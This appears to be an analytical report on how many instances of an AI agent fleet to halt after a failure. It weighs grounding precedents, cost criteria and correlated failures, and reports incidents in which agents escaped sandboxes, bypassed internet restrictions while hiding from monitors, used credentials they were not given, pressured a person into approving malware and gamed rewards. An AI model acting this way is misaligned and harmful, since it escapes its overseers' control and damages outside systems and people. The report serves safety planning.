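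US aviation law contains a version of the argument from identical copies. The FAA issues a mandatory correction when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and considers that condition likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, so a shared design alone is not enough.

The FAA set no date for the 737 MAX's return to service. It lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, once it had approved a new design and specified the corrections for each aircraft. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists tests of software failures, two rounds of software audits, trials with airline crews and a certification flight before that decision. Pilots needed new training, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that each aircraft needed a sensor test and a trial flight before carrying passengers again. OpenAI's condition for resuming training after its September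 2026 pause was far less specific. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had to be confident that it had additional safeguards.

The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, as 2LT reported. Stopping the fleet after the Lion Air crash would probably have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. A US House committee wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" between the crashes, according to Good Morning America. A rule of grounding every model after one crash would have prevented that gamble, but it would also ground safe models after crashes unrelated to their design.

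### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states as well.

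The California DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a safety driver after one collision, but the collision was not the only reason. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reports that the company had failed to disclose the full details of the collision. That makes a broad halt easier to defend, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of one failure can't tell which of its cars are safe. The DMV still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver on board, so the company could keep working on the fault.

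The suspension had no end date. The DMV would not restore the permits until Cruise had completed a list of steps to the agency's satisfaction. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision, since any of them might have tried to pull over in the same situation. Its driverless taxis never returned to service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Although the halt was formally reversible, the business did not survive it. Cruise's handling of the incident probably contributed to that as much as the suspension did.

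### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had released the update over 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

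OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update looked good in offline tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called that the wrong decision. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The user trial made things worse because people often like being flattered, so a canary stage that measures approval will tend to favour a sycophantic model.

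On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, and ChatGPT kept working throughout. OpenAI gave no condition for bringing the update back, but it changed its rules for later updates so that behaviour problems could block a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

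OpenAI rolled back the whole fleet, which caused little disruption because a working version was available to replace the faulty one. The rollback is weaker support for halting a fleet after a single failure, because one flattering answer would hardly count as a serious incident and OpenAI recognised the problem from a pattern across many conversations.

### How often a strict rule would stop the fleet

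The objection that a strict rule would keep a large fleet stopped holds even when failures are rare. Suppose the fleet does a million runs a day and fails once in 100,000 runs. It would average ten failures per day of operation, or one every 2.4 hours. If each failure stops the fleet for a day while it is investigated, the fleet will run about 9% of the time. Making the model ten times safer would still leave an average of one failure per day of operation.

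When one alarm is enough to halt the fleet, false alarms can cause frequent halts even if the model never fails. If a fleet does a million runs a day and the monitor raises one false alarm per million runs, the chance of a false halt on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Limiting false halts to about one a year would require a monitor that raises only one false alarm per 365 million runs.

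False alarms also weaken the Bayesian argument. If the monitor in the earlier example raises one false alarm in 100,000 runs, a single unconfirmed flag in the first 1,000 runs means about a 64% chance that the version is bad, not 95%. The flag might still justify stopping one instance or freezing the rollout, but a person should check the flag before the operator stops the fleet.

If reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred, false halts fall from 63% of days to about 1%. But during the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August 2026 rule allows for the check, a fleet doing a million runs a day completes about 21,000 runs. A version that commits a severe act once in a thousand runs would commit about 21 more in that time.

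Railways compromise between stopping at once and waiting for someone to check. Perez explains that on current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. An operator of AI agents could similarly have each flag suspend dangerous permissions, such as deleting records, while a reviewer decides whether to stop the fleet.

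### Acts that should never occur

Defenders of the strict rule can accept all of these calculations and apply the rule only to confirmed, severe acts that should never occur. A fleet might then run for months without a halt, and one such act would be strong evidence of a bad version, as in the top row of the table. This works only if the operator can define these acts in advance.

The kind of failure that triggers a halt also has to be rare, which is hard to establish. OpenAI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra produced 34 severe flags, or about 630 per million tasks, which is far too many for a rule that halts the whole fleet after one. No task reached the highest severity level, but by the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to 55 per million.

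A definition of serious failure can be too narrow or too broad. A rule against disclosing private information would not have covered either of the recent incidents Condon describes, in which OpenAI's agents went further than anyone had asked. In one, agents found developer keys that gave access to US Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. In the other, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. A rule against using credentials that nobody had given the agent would cover the first incident. A rule against publishing anything without permission would cover the second, but it would probably also stop the fleet over trivial mistakes.

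The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes two cases that differ widely in how well they would justify a halt. During a test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware, and it was very hard to divert even after the company told it that real people were involved. Almost any sensible list of failures that warrant a halt would include this one. In July 2026, an instance of Claude Haiku 4.5 that was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, where the system marked it as spam. Halting every Haiku instance would have been hard to justify, because the act, though it sounds alarming, was close to what the instance had been told to do.

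The clearest definitions of a serious failure refer to boundaries the operator has already set, such as permissions, credentials and the limits of a test environment. A reviewer can check within minutes whether an agent crossed one, without working out the damage or the motive. OpenAI's August rule takes this approach by referring to critical security boundaries. The approach can also cover failed attempts to get around a restriction, since the operator can list attempts as well as successes.

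Such a list would not have included GPT-4o's flattery, which crossed no boundary in any single conversation. So operators also need someone with the authority to stop the fleet for an unforeseen reason, as the FAA and the California DMV could. That person needs rules for deciding when to use it. HSToday reports that after the 737 MAX crashes, the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

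Even with a good definition of when to halt, the operator must still decide how many instances to stop. If an agent broke out of its test environment because a required file was missing, the operator has a reason to stop every instance that might meet the same problem. An instance that has only been summarising documents, with no internet access, may have the same weights but no way to do the same.

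## The case for matching the halt to what the failing instances share

People who favour a scoped halt would leave an instance that summarises documents running unless it shares a suspected cause with the instances that failed. That cause may be the model version, a system prompt, a tool, a memory store, the environment where the task runs, or a customer whose requests provoke the failure.

In the invented case, suppose all three failing instances used the same tool for editing records, and 40 of the 1,000 instances on the new version use it. Stopping only the three would leave 37 others working with the same version and tool. Stopping all 20,000 would interrupt thousands of instances that don't use the tool. If the tool is the cause, a scoped halt would stop only those 40.

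### Finding the shared component

Three failing instances can have a tool in common by chance. If the tool had nothing to do with the failures, the chance that all three would fall among its 40 users is

(40 × 39 × 38) / (1,000 × 999 × 998)

or about 1 in 17,000. Even an operator who checked a hundred components of that size would have less than a 1% chance of finding such a coincidence. But if 500 of the 1,000 instances used the tool, the chance would be about 12%, and the same three failures would be weak evidence against it. This method can't single out a component that nearly every instance uses, such as the weights.

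The three failing instances also share the new version. To separate the tool's effect from the version's, the operator can check the instances that use the tool on the old version. Suppose there are 760 of them. Three of the 40 instances that use the tool on the new version have failed, so if the tool alone were responsible, about 57 of the 760 should have failed too. If none has, the tool probably causes failures only in combination with the new version, and the operator can leave the 760 running.

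Financial firms often lack the records needed for such comparisons, as Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap*. They check whether an AI component is accurate and fair, but often don't record which of their important services would stop without it. Without that record, a firm would struggle to find the instances in a suspect group, or to estimate how halting them would affect its services.

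### The procedure

As a stop rule, the scoped halt has six steps:

1. Stop the failing instance and save its records.
2. Freeze the expansion of the new version.
3. List everything the failing instance shares with other instances.
4. Halt the groups that share a component under suspicion.
5. Widen the halt if a failure appears outside those groups.
6. Restart one group at a time, on evidence specified before the restart.

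Saving the records comes first because people tend to keep whatever supports their first theory. An engineer who already blames the tool may save the tool's logs and lose the instance's memory. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal from August 2026, also makes preserving evidence the first priority, before anyone settles on an explanation.

Halting a group can mean restricting what it does rather than switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can restrict a model already in use by blocking particular users, limiting how many requests the model accepts, taking away a tool, reducing how much the model may do on its own, or withdrawing it altogether. In the invented case, the operator could remove the record-editing tool from the 40 instances and let them carry on with other work. This interrupts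 less work than stopping them, but it only helps if the tool is at fault.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of customers, such as emergency services, who would keep access when others lose it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, attackers get past a model's safeguards, and the company considers leaving the model available to such customers but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts and continue from there. An operator can safely exempt a group from a halt only if the problem can't spread to that group.

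A failure outside the halted groups means the operator has blamed the wrong component or there is more than one cause. Either way, the operator has to return to the list and halt more instances.

### A criterion for halting a group

To decide whether a suspicion is strong enough, the operator can compare the harm that a halt would prevent with what the halt would cost. Take a group of N instances that share a component, and let

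- p be the probability that the component is at fault,
- r be the number of extra harmful acts each instance would commit per hour if it is,
- H be the harm from each act, in dollars, and
- c be the cost of halting one instance for an hour.

If the group keeps running, the expected harm per hour is N × p × r × H. Halting it costs N × c per hour. The operator should therefore halt the group when

N × p × r × H > N × c

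Since N appears on both sides, it cancels, leaving

p × r × H > c

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the component is at fault, a faulty component would cause one harmful act per 1,000 instance-hours, and each act does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.001 × $100,000 = $50 per instance-hour. If halting an instance costs $5 an hour, the operator should halt the group. If the chance of a fault were only 2%, the expected harm would be $2 per instance-hour, and the operator should let the group continue.

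The decision whether to halt is the same for 40 instances as for 4,000. The larger group would do a hundred times as much harm, but halting it would also forgo a hundred times as much benefit.

Nobody can estimate p precisely in the first hour, but the operator only needs to know whether p is above the break-even point, c / (r × H), which is 5% with these figures. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the harm from each act.

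| Harm per act | Halt the group if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | never worth halting |
| $10,000 | 50% |
| $100,000 | 5% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| $10,000,000 | 0.05% |

The top row matches the case for tolerance. Even a component that is certainly at fault does only $1 of harm per instance-hour, so the operator should repair it while the group keeps working. In the bottom row, a very slight suspicion is enough to justify a halt. Every instance shares something with the one that failed, so the operator would probably halt the whole fleet. Much of the disagreement between the three views is therefore about how much harm a failure does and how likely other instances are to share its cause.

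The criterion can also favour halting a group that is probably safe. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the tool is at fault and a 30% chance that the new version itself is. The expected harm from each of the 960 instances that have the version but not the tool is still $30 an hour, so the operator should halt them too.

Group size matters again if a halt has fixed costs. Suppose a halt lasts ten hours, and checking a group of any size before it restarts takes $2,000 worth of someone's time. For 40 instances, the check adds $5 to the cost of each instance-hour, raising it to $10. For four instances, it adds $50, raising the cost to $55, which is slightly more than the $50 of harm the halt would prevent per instance-hour.

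Large groups are more dangerous when harmful behavior can spread between instances. Suppose each harmful act has a 1% chance of causing each other instance in the group to commit one. At a 2% chance of a fault, the expected harm in a group of 40 rises from $2 to about $2.80 per instance-hour, which is below the $5 cost of halting. In a group of 400 it rises to about $10, so the operator should halt the group. These figures count only one round of spread, and further rounds would raise both.

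The harm from each instance-hour of downtime also varies. Shelby says British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear. Halting the first few hundred instances may only slow the service down, while halting the last few may push it past that limit. A fallback, such as an older model or human staff, reduces the harm and so justifies halting on weaker evidence.

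Operators can use the same figures to estimate how much evidence a restart needs. At $100,000 per harmful act and $5 per instance-hour, a group is worth running only if it commits fewer than one harmful act per 20,000 instance-hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 60,000 instance-hours without a harmful act, or about two months of continuous work for 40 instances. After a severe failure, running the group to collect this evidence is too slow and too risky. Operators need other grounds for a restart, such as a repair to the suspected component and tests that recreate the conditions of the failure.

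### OpenAI's workload-by-workload restart

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI largely based its halt on what agents could do. It paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and quarantined the weights of the internal research model that drove most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Treating shared weights as a sufficient reason to halt would have meant stopping every instance of GPT-5.6 Sol, wherever it ran, but OpenAI reported that the events did not affect the availability of its products.

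OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly. It reviewed workloads individually, letting some resume under the new controls and requiring changes to others. By 18 August many workloads involving its unreleased model Astra were still paused, because OpenAI required the strictest safeguards for Astra and for all work on cybersecurity. It moved safety and alignment research to the new systems before other work. This order makes sense under the criterion, because halting research that might explain the failure is unusually harmful.

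OpenAI restricted work on Astra, which was not involved in the attack, because early tests suggested that its cyber capabilities might be at the "Critical" level, the highest in the company's safety policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that the company halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. The halt therefore applied to a combination of model and missing safeguards, much like the combination of version and tool in the invented case.

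In September OpenAI extended a halt from one training run to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An agent in that run had got around the company's restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it had judged the run safe on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI widened the halt because the incident revealed a gap in the network restrictions, which other runs relied on too.

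OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. These conditions were more specific than the general confidence in its safeguards that Condon reported. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

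For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,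 but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's selective pauses

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in which an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a partial pause in the company's work. The company paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused, for several weeks, the higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

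Anthropic set different restart conditions for different groups. It resumed its own cybersecurity tests after moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation and installing a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed an updated classifier. Outside testers could resume once they followed new practices, such as checking the isolation before every test and confirming that each task can be solved. These rules did not apply to customers using models with their normal safeguards in place.

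Earlier in the year, Anthropic had checked its training environments more broadly. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, after finding that it was creating new ones faster than it could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. But when deciding what to exclude, reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated monitors, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

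Anthropic's work also shows why halting a faulty component may not be enough. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Removing a faulty environment protects later training, but a model already trained on it may have the tendency to misbehave in its weights, in which case every instance of that model has it.

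In that situation the operator can return to weights from before the faulty training. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier copy of the model.

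### What safety frameworks say about withdrawal

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks that 12 companies have published for managing severe risks from AI. One common element is a commitment to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability emerges before the company has suitable safeguards. The commitment applies once the model has the capability, whether or not any instance has used it. It doesn't settle how many instances to stop when three of them delete records without permission.

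Some of the best-known commitments to pause were about development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026.

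Developers' incident plans come closer to a stop rule. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, published OpenAI's description of its plans, which include escalation thresholds, response leaders and on-call staff. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a more detailed approach in 2023. In one of their examples, there is clear evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has solved the problem. For the most serious cases, they suggest taking the model off the market until independent reviewers approve its return. They add that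 the developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it isn't clear that going back to one would help. These measures require the developer to control access, so they wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Companies have withdrawn whole models before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either model by then, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many businesses have built on. Even a detailed framework would need an agreed limit, and METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

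### When the cause is still unknown

The main objection to a scoped halt is that operators usually have to decide which instances to stop before they know the cause. If they guess too narrowly, instances with the same fault keep running, and people may become less vigilant because the company appears to have dealt with the problem.

OpenAI's experience supports this objection. In early July 2026 it repaired the service its agents had misused and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after that attack were also insufficient.

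According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found cases besides the September incident in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, so people assumed the attempt had failed, but its requests had gone out. This weakens the fifth step of the procedure, because an operator who sees no failures outside the halted groups may have a monitor that misses them.

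Causes can stay uncertain for a long time. A month after reporting its incidents, Anthropic still had not established how far its models had understood that they were on the real internet. It later acknowledged in a follow-up that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

Supporters of scoped halts reply that the operator should start with a broad halt and narrow it as evidence arrives. OpenAI did roughly this in July, when it stopped a broad class of research runs and then cleared them individually. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar practice in medical trials. Three companies paused trials of COVID-19 vaccines or treatments after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. In such cases, an independent board investigates and may recommend restarting, restarting slowly with more tests, or staying stopped.

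Starting with a wide halt can be expensive. At $5 per instance-hour, halting the example fleet of 20,000 costs $100,000 an hour, halting the 1,000 instances of the new version costs $5,000, and halting the 40 tool users costs $200. If it takes six hours to rule out the fault in the old version, halting its 19,000 instances for that time adds $570,000. By the criterion, this is worth paying only if the chance that the old version shares the fault is more than 5%. If the old version has worked for months without such a failure, the chance is probably lower, and the operator should begin by halting only the new version.

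A wide halt also removes a source of evidence, because the operator can no longer observe how the stopped instances behave. The operator has to recreate the failure in isolation, running the same task many times and changing one component at a time. Anthropic is doing something similar in its investigation by rerunning its models with targeted changes to the test environment. If the failures disappear when the operator replaces the tool, instances that don't use it can probably restart. If the failures continue no matter which component the operator replaces, the weights are the remaining likely cause, and the scoped halt has to cover every instance of that model version.

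## Whether copies with the same weights fail together

A fault in the weights puts every instance of a version at risk, but it doesn't make them all fail at once. Suppose an operator knows from long experience that a version deletes the wrong record in one task out of 1,000, whatever the task. After one instance does this, the chance that another will do it on its next task is still one in 1,000.

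Failures in a real fleet can still be related, either because nobody knows the version's failure rate yet or because one trigger reaches many instances.

Uncertainty about the failure rate is mostly a problem with new versions. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so the operator expects 1% on average. If the first instance fails its task, the higher rate becomes 19 times as likely as the lower one, and the operator should now put the second instance's chance of failing at about 1.8%. The first failure changes the operator's estimate of the rate both instances share, but it doesn't affect the second instance itself. The Bayesian argument for a fleet-wide halt relies on this kind of dependence, which fades as more runs make the rate clear.

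Copies can fail together when they all encounter the same trigger, such as a date, a document or a broken tool. Suppose 500 instances use a calendar tool to decide which customer accounts have expired, and the tool returns the wrong date on 29 February. The instances may have a perfect record until that morning, when all 500 may delete accounts that are still in use. More runs will eventually give an accurate estimate of an unknown failure rate, but they reveal a trigger only if it is present in some of them, so running thousands more tasks in January would not have revealed this fault.

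### How correlation reduces the value of extra runs

The correlation r measures how closely two instances' failures are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the instances always fail or succeed together. Suppose N instances each do one task, each fails with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation. Each instance adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures. Counting each pair in both orders, there are N(N − 1) pairs, and each adds r × p(1 − p). The total is

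variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 1,000 instances and a 1% failure rate, the operator should expect ten failures on average. If the instances are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and a count of 22 or more would occur less than once in a thousand times. If r is 0.05, the bracketed term is about 51 and the standard deviation rises to about 22, so a count of 22 would be unremarkable.

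Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is how many independent runs would estimate the failure rate equally well. Here, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of 1,000/51, or about 20.

| Runs | Effective sample size if r = 0.001 | If r = 0.01 | If r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 |
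| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 20 |

The effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, however many instances the operator adds. Even a correlation of 0.001 halves the value of 1,000 runs.

A trigger can easily produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose something in the environment makes 6% of tasks fail on one day in six, and no tasks fail on the other days. The average failure rate is 1%, and the correlation between two tasks on the same day is about 0.05. A canary stage that runs 1,000 tasks in one day has an 83% chance of producing no failures. If failures were independent, with the same average rate, that chance would be about 0.004%.

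The operator could detect this correlation only by comparing many days, because the failure rate is constant within any one day and the failures look independent. The formula is also a simplification, because the correlation in a real fleet varies between pairs of instances. Two instances that use the same tool or work for the same customer are more likely to meet the same trigger.

### The beta-factor model

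Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a similar problem with backup equipment. A simple method they use is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once. If each unit fails with probability p, the chance that two units both fail is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The βp term covers common causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that coincide. If two units each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009², or about 0.11%. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if the units were independent, would give only 0.01%. Almost all of the 0.11% comes from the common cause, so adding a third unit lowers the chance of total failure only to about 0.10%.

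In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

An operator might have a second instance approve every deletion. In the beta-factor model, β is the share of an instance's failures that hit all the instances at once. If the two instances have the same weights, β may be large, and a third or fourth approver would then add very little. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and operators of AI fleets have few such records. The model is also crude for a fleet, because a broken tool may disable 40 instances and leave the rest working.

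### Programs that different people wrote

Before there were AI agents to copy, software engineers tried to avoid shared failures through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two US universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

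The researchers then ran every program on another million tests. Of the programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, based on the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

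Roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and they occurred across both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer works with limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of inaccuracy. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites later work in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced the number of shared failures. Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

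One explanation for shared failures is that some tasks are hard for every program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model of this effect to AI. Suppose a tenth of tasks are hard, and each program fails 10% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails 1% of all tasks. The chance that two programs both fail the same randomly chosen task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. That is ten times the 0.01% that independence predicts, even though one program's failure on a given task doesn't make the other's more likely.

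Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On 429 of the million further tests, at least two of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

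The most common mistake was in geometry. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake. Ron and colleagues examined 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, where both programs in each pair had failed at least once. In 87 pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

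### Copies of one model on the same task

Comparing two instances of one model is more relevant to a fleet. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran pairs of agents on 18,000 missions. They used fixed rules, not an AI judge, to determine whether each agent had broken its contract, meaning the conditions its work had to meet.

In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran the same small model from the French company Mistral. The first agent failed 39.4% of these missions and the second failed 37.2%. They failed together on 36.3% of the missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

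In the other missions, the researchers replaced one agent's model. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the second agent failed, depending on how the first had done.

| Models the two agents ran | Second agent's failure rate when the first failed | When the first succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92% | 1% |
| Different models, same vendor | 97% | 21% |
| Different models, different vendors | 87% | 6% |

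The rates in the middle row are high partly because the replacement was a weaker model, which failed about half of its missions. After allowing for such differences, Bhardwaj and colleagues found a significantly weaker association between failures when the models differed. Choosing a different vendor as well did not consistently weaken the association further, and it remained strong in every case.

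When one instance handed its work to another instance of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions that either of them failed. Contact between them may have caused some of these joint failures, but the rate was still about 83% in a design where the agents never saw each other's work.

In the handoff missions with one model, the correlation was about 0.92. At that level, 1,000 instances with the same mission would provide little more information than one. Most instances in a fleet have different tasks, so the correlation between two chosen at random is probably far lower. This experiment doesn't measure that. The high correlation matters most when many instances receive the same instruction or file.

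The model in this experiment also failed more than a third of its missions, whereas operators care most about very rare acts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are extremely low. If two instances each fail on one task in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one task in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would take 300 million paired runs without a joint failure.

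### Different models with the same mistakes

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

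Two models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also describes mistakes becoming more similar as models become more capable. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

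Shared mistakes also affect monitors, many of which are language models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grader.

Suppose a fleet commits a forbidden act in 1% of tasks, and the monitor misses 10% of forbidden acts in general but 60% of the kind this fleet tends to commit. The monitor will then miss a forbidden act in 0.6% of tasks, rather than the 0.1% an operator might expect from the general miss rate. Ghanem proposes testing for this by comparing how often a checker misses a model's own faults with how often it misses faults that someone else created. In this example the ratio is 6, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model and the monitor fail independently.

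### Measurements of unsafe acts

These experiments all measured ordinary failures, such as wrong answers, faulty programs and missed requirements. An unsafe act also needs an opportunity, such as permission to delete a file, so unsafe acts could be more or less correlated than wrong answers. Studies of unsafe acts mostly measure how often models commit them under certain conditions, and don't measure how often two copies of one model both commit the same act.

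The studies show that one condition can make a very rare act common. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ran 16 models on matched tasks with and without particular hazards in the environment. Failures the paper calls authority breaks occurred in 0.0% of runs without any hazard and in 43.1% of runs with the relevant one. The rate of what it calls boundary writes rose from 0.5% to 24.5%. These are averages over all 16 models, so any one model's rate may be quite different.

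Conditions that trigger unsafe acts in one model may have little effect on another. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Mistral 7B followed the rules in the simplest scenarios but broke them much more often in ambiguous or complex ones. Llama 3.1 often broke the rules even in simple scenarios. Both models are far less capable than current ones, so the difference between them matters more here than how often each broke the rules.

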